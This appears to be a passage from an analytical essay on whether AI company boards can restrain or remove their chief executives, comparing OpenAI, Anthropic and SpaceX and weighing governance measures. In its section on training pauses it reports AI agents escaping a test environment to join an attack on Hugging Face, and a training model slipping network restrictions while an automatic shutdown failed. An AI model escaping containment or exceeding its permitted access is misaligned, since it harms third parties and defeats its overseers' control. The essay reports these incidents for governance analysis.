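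Directors' business interests could also affect their judgment. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy document critical of the company, cites disclosures from the Musk case, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares. Taylor also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. The document calls these arrangements self-dealing, but the contracts may have been on fair terms, and directors with a conflict can abstain. Still, D'Angelo is the only remaining director who voted to dismiss Altman, and if he has a personal stake in OpenAI's suppliers, he could lose money in another crisis.

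### What the outside review found

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation that Altman had accepted. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and they had not expected to destabilise the company.

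WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the directors were not obliged to dismiss him, but it leaves open whether a reasonable board could have chosen to. The original complaint was that Altman had misled the directors. Outsiders cannot judge whether he did, because OpenAI did not publish the full findings or the evidence.

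The review may have made a second dismissal harder but more likely to last. Directors would be ignoring published criticism if they again acted without an inquiry, but holding one gives a chief executive time to rally support. A board that had investigated, heard Altman's side and prepared a successor would more easily persuade staff and investors to accept its decision. Market Basket's directors took that slower approach in 2025. OpenAI's board also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, which could give directors information that does not come through the chief executive.

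### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, and criticism from former employees and others. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It controls the company despite this minority stake because it has a special right to appoint directors.

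Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. Under the same memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*.

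OpenAI's safety committee was much less independent at first. When the company formed it in May 2024, its members included Altman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. It could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee that could delay releases, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Kolter became its chair.

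The directors of 2023 could presumably have ordered a halt to a release as well, since they controlled the whole company. The committee's explicit power matters because it gives directors a recognised way to restrain Altman without trying to remove him. With the rule used earlier for a director's decision, suppose that stopping one release is worth half as much as a successful dismissal (B = 1 instead of 2), while a failed attempt costs the director only a sixth as much (C = 0.5 instead of 3). The director would then act if the chance of success were above

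0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

compared with 60% for a dismissal. The figures are invented, but employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of their leader.

Accounts of who has the final say over a release seem to conflict. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker writes that Altman or someone he designates ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough, but according to CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say. The likely explanation is that Altman decides whether to release a model and the committee can overrule him. A release therefore goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem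 and chooses to intervene.

It is doubtful that part-time directors can do that, a concern the Not For Private Gain campaigners raised a month after the restructuring. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public.

### How far the two boards overlap

The overlap between the boards of the Foundation and the commercial company, OpenAI Group, has shrunk only slightly since the restructuring. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, all of the Foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the Group's board.

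OpenAI's own announcements also imply that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors serve on the Group's board. Eight Foundation directors remained after Summers resigned, and all but Kolter had a vote on the Group's board. Vélez and Vince joined both boards. Christiano joined only the Foundation's board and attends the Group's meetings as a non-voting observer.

The memorandum had given OpenAI a year to add a second director who served only the nonprofit, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before that deadline. The attorney general therefore made the seat necessary, but the existing directors chose who would fill it.

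Despite the overlap, a dismissal now needs a smaller proportion of the directors to agree. If the nine shared directors make up the whole Group board, five votes could dismiss Altman. If he voted against, that would be five of the other eight. In 2023 it took all four of the directors other than Altman and Brockman. Suppose each director had a 50% chance of supporting a dismissal, independently of the others. The chance of a majority would have been

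0.5⁴ ≈ 6% in 2023, and 93/256 ≈ 36% in 2026

where 93 is the number of ways in which at least five of eight directors can agree, out of 256 possible combinations of votes. Real directors influence one another, so these are not forecasts, but they show that the voting arithmetic has not become less favourable to a dismissal.

Six of the Foundation's 11 directors could also replace the Group's board with people willing to dismiss Altman. If Kolter and Christiano supported this, they would need only four of the eight directors besides Altman who sit on both boards. Those four would have to remove their own colleagues, which would be a far more open conflict than a vote on the chief executive.

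### Who ordered the training pauses

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed testing environment. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models for two weeks from late July. It did not announce the pause until 18 August.

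Meanwhile, OpenAI had slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required this step. The largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

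All the public evidence suggests that management ordered both pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first as something "we" did and never mentions the board or its committee. Under the new procedures, the safety, security and research teams are expected to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In September, Micah Carroll, an employee, said publicly that work would remain stopped until the company had strengthened its systems. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told employees he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies.

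This does not prove that the committee did nothing. It may have asked for the pauses in private, or managers may have paused because they expected the committee to step in. In the second case, the committee's power would be working well without anyone seeing it. But managers also had other reasons to stop. Agents that attack other companies expose OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations, and they could damage a future share offering. OpenAI had by then decided to delay that offering (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

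The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept costly delays, but they show little about the board, because oversight matters most when directors and managers disagree, and nobody has reported a disagreement. The known incidents also happened during training and testing, whereas the clearest power in the memorandum is over releases. The committee can demand changes to safety procedures, which probably covers training too, but there is no public example of it doing so against management's wishes.

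### What the committee hears

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's working norms. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

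The three have an obvious interest in presenting their dismissal as unjustified, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss people who work on safety. But if they are right about the mood among their colleagues, the committee has a problem that its legal powers cannot solve, because part-time directors learn about risks largely from staff. The board's case against Altman in 2023 also depended on what his executives were willing to tell it. Still, the three knew whom to write to, and no such independent committee existed when Sutskever wrote his memo.

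Critics sometimes overstate how much safety work OpenAI has abandoned. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams as dissolved, including the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. However, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI maintains the team still exists.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who can judge technical evidence himself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Having said this publicly,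 he would risk his reputation by staying silent about a serious failure. However, he has only one vote, and none on the board that would normally dismiss Altman.

### Stronger checks and an untested power

Outside supervision of OpenAI has grown substantially since 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, as California law and a European Union code of practice now require. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents. OpenAI has also agreed to admit outside assessors. Regulators and assessors can obtain information even if the directors are unwilling to ask for it.

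Little of this outside supervision seems to result from Altman's failed removal. The attorneys general had power over the restructuring because OpenAI was a charity, and the investigations followed the incidents of 2026. The crisis may have helped by drawing attention to OpenAI's governance. Without the increase in outside supervision since 2023, it would be much harder to argue that Altman faces more restraint today.

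The changes that came directly with Altman's return are more mixed. Most of his opponents left the board, and he soon regained his own seat. But he first had to accept an investigation overseen by directors he had not chosen alone. Since then, nobody has publicly tested whether the board could dismiss him permanently. OpenAI's directors may therefore have become better at restraining particular decisions but less willing to remove Altman.

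OpenAI's board has not tried again to remove Altman, but that is weak evidence about whether reinstating him weakened its oversight. At the ordinary 3% yearly rate of forced exits, about 91% of chief executives would go three years without being forced out, so the same three years would be equally uninformative at Nvidia. At least three explanations are consistent with the lack of a second attempt.

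| Why the board has not tried again | What else should be true | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Directors know of serious problems but think a dismissal would fail again | Most staff backed Altman in 2023, and any complaints the directors have discussed since are private |
| Satisfaction | Directors are well informed and think he is the best person for the job | Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously his fellow directors took the risks |
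| Better management | Altman is more open with the board, and problems reach it early | Managers paused training themselves, but Australia's government learned only in September of a breach in June |

The evidence in the last column is weak in every row. A new director is unlikely to criticise his colleagues on the day he joins. The delay in telling Australia could mean that OpenAI's managers were slow to inform everyone, or that they discovered the breach late. There is no public record of when the directors heard about it. The explanations can also be true together, since a board might be satisfied with most of what Altman does and afraid to challenge the rest.

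OpenAI's success makes it even harder to separate the effect of Altman's reinstatement from the effect of his perceived value to the company. By October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, almost six times the valuation in the share sale pending when the board dismissed him. Under Hamdani and Kastiel's rule, directors who attribute much of that growth to Altman would tolerate more from him even if he had never been dismissed and reinstated in 2023.

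Sutskever's testimony is another reason for caution. While he was an OpenAI director, he considered removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023 and was waiting for the votes. To outsiders, the board seemed content with Altman during that time. It would look the same today whether every director supported him or several were waiting for a better moment to remove him.

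## Governance designs for restraining the leaders of AI companies

An attempt to remove a leader can fail because the directors know too little to make their case, staff or investors threaten to leave, the board has no successor ready, or the leader can replace the directors afterwards. A design that prevents one of these problems may not prevent the others. In 2023, nobody outside OpenAI's board could vote its directors out, yet three of the four who had dismissed Altman gave up their seats within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

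### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading as a listed company on 19 November 2026. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this legal form because it lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

Anthropic gave some control over its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust was to start by choosing one of five directors and gain a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust now appoints and can remove four of the seven directors.

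Anthropic's seven co-founders effectively choose three of the company's directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes a special share held by a company the co-founders own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of those three directors, but no claim on profits.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, put the holding of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about 2%. Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, point to slightly less. Each founder has about 240 million shares, and a charitable fund with 846.8 million shares holds about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own roughly

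(7 × 240) ÷ (846.8 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 10%

They have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would not reduce the special share's votes. A founder who gives away ordinary ten-vote shares usually gives up votes too.

### Could Anthropic's board dismiss its chief executive?

The trust's four directors are a majority of the seven-member board, so they could dismiss Amodei over the objections of the other three, but only if all four agreed. The other three are Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and a director whom the company had not yet named in September. If each of the trust's directors were equally likely to vote either way, the chance that all four would vote to dismiss him would be about 6%, the same as at OpenAI in 2023.

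According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October, so its directors could not outvote the other three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own job.

Anthropic's trustees can replace a director who wavers under pressure, which nobody could do for OpenAI's board in 2023. But staff angry about a leader's dismissal could press the trustees to use the same power to appoint directors willing to reinstate him. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. A fall in the share price would cost them nothing personally, but they might worry a great deal about the collapse of a company whose mission they believe in.

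After a dismissal, the founders could keep Amodei on the board, but they could not use their 50.1% to remove the four directors who had voted against him. They would have to change or override the trust, which takes more than their own votes. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust (Fortune, 2026), and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had argued that this might make the trust useless against determined shareholders. In the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Employees other than the founders hold a separate class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters.

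This rule protects the trust from founders who lack the staff's support. But at OpenAI in 2023, a popular leader joined forces with most of his senior colleagues and nearly all the staff. They had to rely on threats, while the same coalition at Anthropic would have a lawful way to win. Directors who foresee that may decide not to act.

A majority of the founders directs the special share, so with seven founders, Amodei needs three others to control its votes. If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The number he needs falls as founders leave, because the share lasts until the number remaining has been below three for 90 days. If only three remained, including both Amodei siblings, the siblings could together direct 50.1% of the votes.

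Ordinary investors can do little if the trustees neglect their duties. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Even if voting shares made up only half of that, a 10% stake would be worth $75 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but an investor's complaint would most likely be about them.

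Anthropic's trust does less to keep overseers informed. Under the prospectus, it has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The earlier charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust's four current members come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz regards it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

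Anthropic's founders also have a role in choosing directors, which most listed companies would not allow. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement for an independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust makes the final decision on its own four seats, but Amodei, the chief executive's sister, may help decide which other candidates the board considers.

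Anthropic's structure protects best against a leader who tries to replace the directors. It does much less to keep staff from leaving or to provide a successor.

### A company one founder controls

A comparison with SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, shows how much Anthropic's arrangement adds. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic, which spread it among seven people. The SpaceX entries below come from its 2026 prospectus.

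| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Four of seven directors | Holders of the ten-vote shares, nearly all of which Musk owned before the offering |
| Who elects most of the directors | The trust | Holders of the ten-vote shares |
| Votes on general matters | 50.1% for seven founders jointly, plus their ordinary shares | About 82.4% for Musk |

A thorough investigation or a well-prepared successor would be of little use to SpaceX's directors, because they could not dismiss Musk whatever they found. The measures below can help only where someone other than the leader has the power to act.

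### The case against easier removal

Making leaders easier to dismiss also makes mistaken dismissals more common. Suppose 10 of 100 leaders should be dismissed. Under the existing rules, boards dismiss four of those 10 and one of the other 90. Under easier rules, they dismiss eight of the 10 and six of the 90. The change adds four correct dismissals and five mistaken ones, so it is worthwhile only if keeping a bad leader does more than 1.25 times as much harm as losing a good one.

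A reckless leader of an AI company could do enormous harm, which seems to favour making leaders easier to remove. But a board might also mistakenly dismiss a good leader for being cautious. Investors have a reason to replace a chief executive who holds back a profitable model for more testing, and Anthropic's founders justify their special share partly as protection against such pressure.

Investors in companies with unequal voting rights have often done well, too. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. Because founders get extra votes mainly at promising companies, this is weak evidence that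 protecting founders helps.

*Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) offers a better argument for caution. It distinguishes two risks that can deter a director. Directors who go against the chief executive may, for example, lose their board seats, while those who go against the shareholders may see them sell their shares or may suffer damage to their own reputations. Economists had often treated protection from shareholders and dependence on the chief executive as the same thing, because both make dismissals rarer.

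The difference matters when shareholders mistake luck for ability. Suppose a company's result equals the chief executive's quality plus luck, and a typical replacement's quality is 0.

- A chief executive with a quality of +2 has bad luck of −5, for a result of −3. Shareholders blame the chief executive and demand a dismissal. Directors who know better may still give in if they fear the shareholders.
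- A chief executive with a quality of −2 has good luck of +5, for a result of +3. Shareholders are delighted. Directors who know better may keep quiet because they fear the shareholders, the chief executive or both.

Insulating directors from shareholders helps in both cases. Protecting the chief executive from the directors does not correct the shareholders' mistake, and in the second case it shields a chief executive who should leave.

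Fisman and colleagues tested this on dismissals at large US companies between 1994 and 2007, measuring insulation by the number of takeover defences a company had. At well-defended companies, dismissed leaders had performed better beforehand than those dismissed elsewhere, and the leaders whom boards kept also performed better than those kept elsewhere. If shareholders usually judged leaders correctly, both groups should have performed worse, because well-defended boards would dismiss only the very worst leaders. The results suggest that these boards were judging ability, while others were reacting to bad luck. Performance also improved more after a dismissal at well-defended companies, but both theories predict that.

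Insulating directors from shareholders brought the greatest benefits where a large share of the directors were independent or the chief executive was fairly new, so it seemed to work best when directors did not depend on the leader. This finding supports protecting the trust's directors at Anthropic from impatient investors. By itself, it does not support special votes for founders or a rule that lets a chief executive choose the directors who oversee him.

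The evidence is indirect. Companies choose their own takeover defences, and some defences protect managers as well as directors. Fisman and colleagues also acknowledge extensive research linking such defences to lower company value overall. They measure financial performance, but a board may need to dismiss the leader of an AI company for dishonesty or recklessness while profits are excellent.

Their model also complicates the common test of judging oversight by how closely dismissals follow poor results. If results are partly luck, a board that dismisses leaders less often after a bad year may be exercising better judgment. The weaker link between results and dismissals on co-opted boards is therefore worrying mainly because the directors may owe their seats to the leader.

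### Which measure addresses which failure

The table covers eight measures a company could adopt without changing who owns it. "Avoided" means the problem hardly arises, because nobody loses a job.

| Measure | Too little information | Staff or investors leave | No successor | Leader replaces directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected terms for directors | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside consent to remove directors | No | No | No | Yes |
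| Suspension during an investigation | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Named successor | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Published reasons | No | Partly | No | No |
| Staff shares that do not depend on the leader | No | Partly | No | No |
| Power to halt a release | No | Mostly avoided | Avoided | Partly avoided |
| Embedded outside assessors | Yes | No | No | No |

### Protecting the directors who act

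A protected term would stop anyone from removing a director before a fixed date without good cause. In the Chinese voting records, directors dissented less while they still needed reappointment, so the possibility of renewal may matter as much as the length of the term. Directors might therefore be more willing to dissent if they served one long term with no renewal than if they served several short ones. KSL reports that Anthropic plans staggered three-year terms for its board, but only after the founders' special share has lapsed.

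Making directors hard to remove protects lazy or sycophantic directors as much as brave ones. If the leader chose most of the board before the protection began, it would mainly protect the leader's allies. A leader can also get around the protection by adding board seats to weaken critics, unless the charter fixes the board's size. Uber's investors added seats to weaken Travis Kalanick.

Directors would have more flexible protection if no one could remove them without the consent of an outsider, such as a court, a regulator or a body like Anthropic's trust. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. The closest example is the extra nonprofit seat that California's attorney general required at OpenAI, which the existing directors filled.

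This outsider would gain power over the company and might abuse it. President Trump had no formal role in the decision when he lobbied Nvidia's board to take Huang back. A government with a veto over board changes could do far more, including protecting directors who had done it favours.

Neither measure would have protected the directors who left OpenAI's board, because they agreed to go. A company cannot force directors to stay, but it can decide in advance who chooses their replacements. For example, if a director resigned within a year of voting to dismiss the chief executive, the charter could let the remaining independent directors or an outside body fill the seat, and bar the chief executive from proposing candidates. The chief executive would then gain less by driving critics out, but could still lobby whoever makes the choice, as Altman did when he discussed candidates with Microsoft.

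### Suspending the leader and preparing a successor

Suspending a leader lets a board collect evidence while the leader is away and see how staff react before it makes a final decision. This worked for Market Basket's directors in 2025, after an outright dismissal had failed in 2014, although the two attempts differed in other ways.

In the earlier example, a director with a 48% chance of success, who would gain 2 from success and lose 3 from failure, did not act. Now suppose the board suspends the leader first and learns whether a dismissal would hold. If it would not, the board ends the suspension, which embarrasses the director but costs only 1. The expected payoff becomes

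0.48 × 2 − 0.52 × 1 = 0.44

and the director acts. The figures are invented, and the real cost of a withdrawn suspension could be higher, especially if the leader returns angry.

Waiting for an investigation to finish may leave a company without clear direction for months, and an AI developer could lose researchers or customers to rivals in that time. The leader may also turn out to be innocent. Leaders can also bypass the process, as Huang did by resigning and then returning before Nvidia's investigation had finished. A board that wants the findings to inform its decision could rule at the start that nobody may return to the post until it has received them.

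Von Meyerinck and colleagues' voting results and Ewens and Marx's study of start-ups both suggest that it helps to have a capable successor ready. OpenAI's board did not have one in 2023.

Naming a successor can cause trouble, however. The chief executive may see the successor as a rival, and the successor may grow impatient or leave. A chief executive who has a say in the choice can pick someone loyal or obviously unsuitable. At Anthropic the most natural candidates might be other co-founders, who have worked with Amodei for years and whose votes direct the special share. The board could reduce these risks by keeping two candidates, at least one from outside the leader's circle, and asking each privately whether they would take the job after a contested dismissal. Mira Murati's change of sides at OpenAI suggests that directors should not take a successor's willingness for granted.

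### Explaining a dismissal and reassuring staff

OpenAI's directors gave the public only one short explanation for dismissing Altman, so employees had to guess at the rest while his supporters were in close contact with them. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, unfavourable public evidence about a leader makes directors with doubts more willing to speak. Publishing such evidence might also make staff less willing to threaten to resign, though nobody has tested this on a failed removal.

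Publishing detailed reasons for removing a leader can expose the employees who complained, reveal secrets or lead to a libel suit. The board's lawyers will usually prefer to publish as little as possible, and a settlement with the leader may include a promise to keep quiet. A company could require its board to issue a summary by an independent investigator within, say, 60 days, with names removed. But the leader could tell a different story in the meantime, and the crisis at OpenAI lasted only five days.

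Sharma proposes that when a leader overrides a safeguard, a record should name the person who authorised the override and give the reasons before the release goes ahead. Directors would then have evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory or on an executive's willingness to complain.

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, apart from any loyalty to him, because his dismissal put a share sale in doubt. A company could address this by promising to hold scheduled share sales no matter who is chief executive, and to leave pay and vesting dates unchanged for a year after a dismissal. Market Basket's directors made a similar promise in 2025, when they said they would keep bonuses and profit sharing.

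Making such a promise credible is expensive. Outside investors may refuse to buy, and the company would then have to use its own cash when it can least afford to. In a listed company, employees can usually sell in the market, but they would still lose money if the price fell. Compensating them for the whole fall might give some of them a reason to welcome a crisis. A rival can also defeat the plan by matching everyone's pay, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023. No equity plan will keep employees who believe that the company needs its founder.

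### Stopping a release without dismissing anyone

A board that can stop a particular decision has less need to remove the person who made it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, though it is not known to have done so against management's wishes.

Anthropic's rules are less direct. Before each release, a company team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers, and a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the process. In October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate.

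An important exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's decision to proceed with a model relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates similar risks. This gives the trustees a say over some of the most contentious releases, since companies in a race could use this argument to excuse almost anything. But management writes the report, and could avoid this requirement by resting its case mainly on other grounds. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions.

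A halt also has to be affordable. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, directors should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. Figures in Mowshowitz's account give a rough idea of the result at Anthropic. The company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $131 billion in cash. Even if a delay somehow wiped out a whole quarter's revenue, the loss would equal

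16.8 ÷ 131 ≈ 13%

of its cash. A delayed model would cost far less than that, because customers would go on paying for the existing ones. Money need not force the board's hand over one release. A long pause would be another matter, since the company has also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash.

The bigger drawback of halting may be falling behind rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If directors share that position, they will seldom use a power to halt, even if the charter clearly grants it.

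Managers can also get round a halt by calling a new model a minor update, or by using it inside the company without releasing it. A power to halt only releases would not cover training or internal use. Managers can also try to renegotiate the restrictions. An expert interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement if it got in the way of a share offering.

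### Outsiders inside the company

All these measures work better if directors know what is happening. Leaders control much of what reaches a board, and employees may be afraid to go around them. Embedded assessors are outside experts who work within a company and do not depend on its managers for promotion.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential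 information and ask for delays.

AI companies' assessors are only partly comparable to bank examiners, because the companies have admitted them by agreement, while the law requires banks to accept examiners. An assessor who publishes something embarrassing may therefore wonder whether the company will renew the agreement. A first-term director in China is in a similar position. The arrangements are also too new to have produced much evidence. It would be an early sign of independence if an assessor published a critical report that the company plainly had not wanted and still kept its access.

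Giving assessors access also has drawbacks. More people could leak or steal valuable research, and directors might become less vigilant because they assume somebody else is watching. The assessors study AI systems and safety practices, so they might never notice the kind of conduct that led to Altman's dismissal, which concerned what he told his board. They could still help if they saw the same safety information as the directors and could report any mismatch to them.

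The easiest way for a chief executive to avoid scrutiny by assessors is to narrow their scope or let their contract lapse. A company could make this harder by having its independent directors, or at Anthropic the trust, sign the contract and decide whether to renew it. The assessors would then report to people who can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive could not quietly let the contract lapse.
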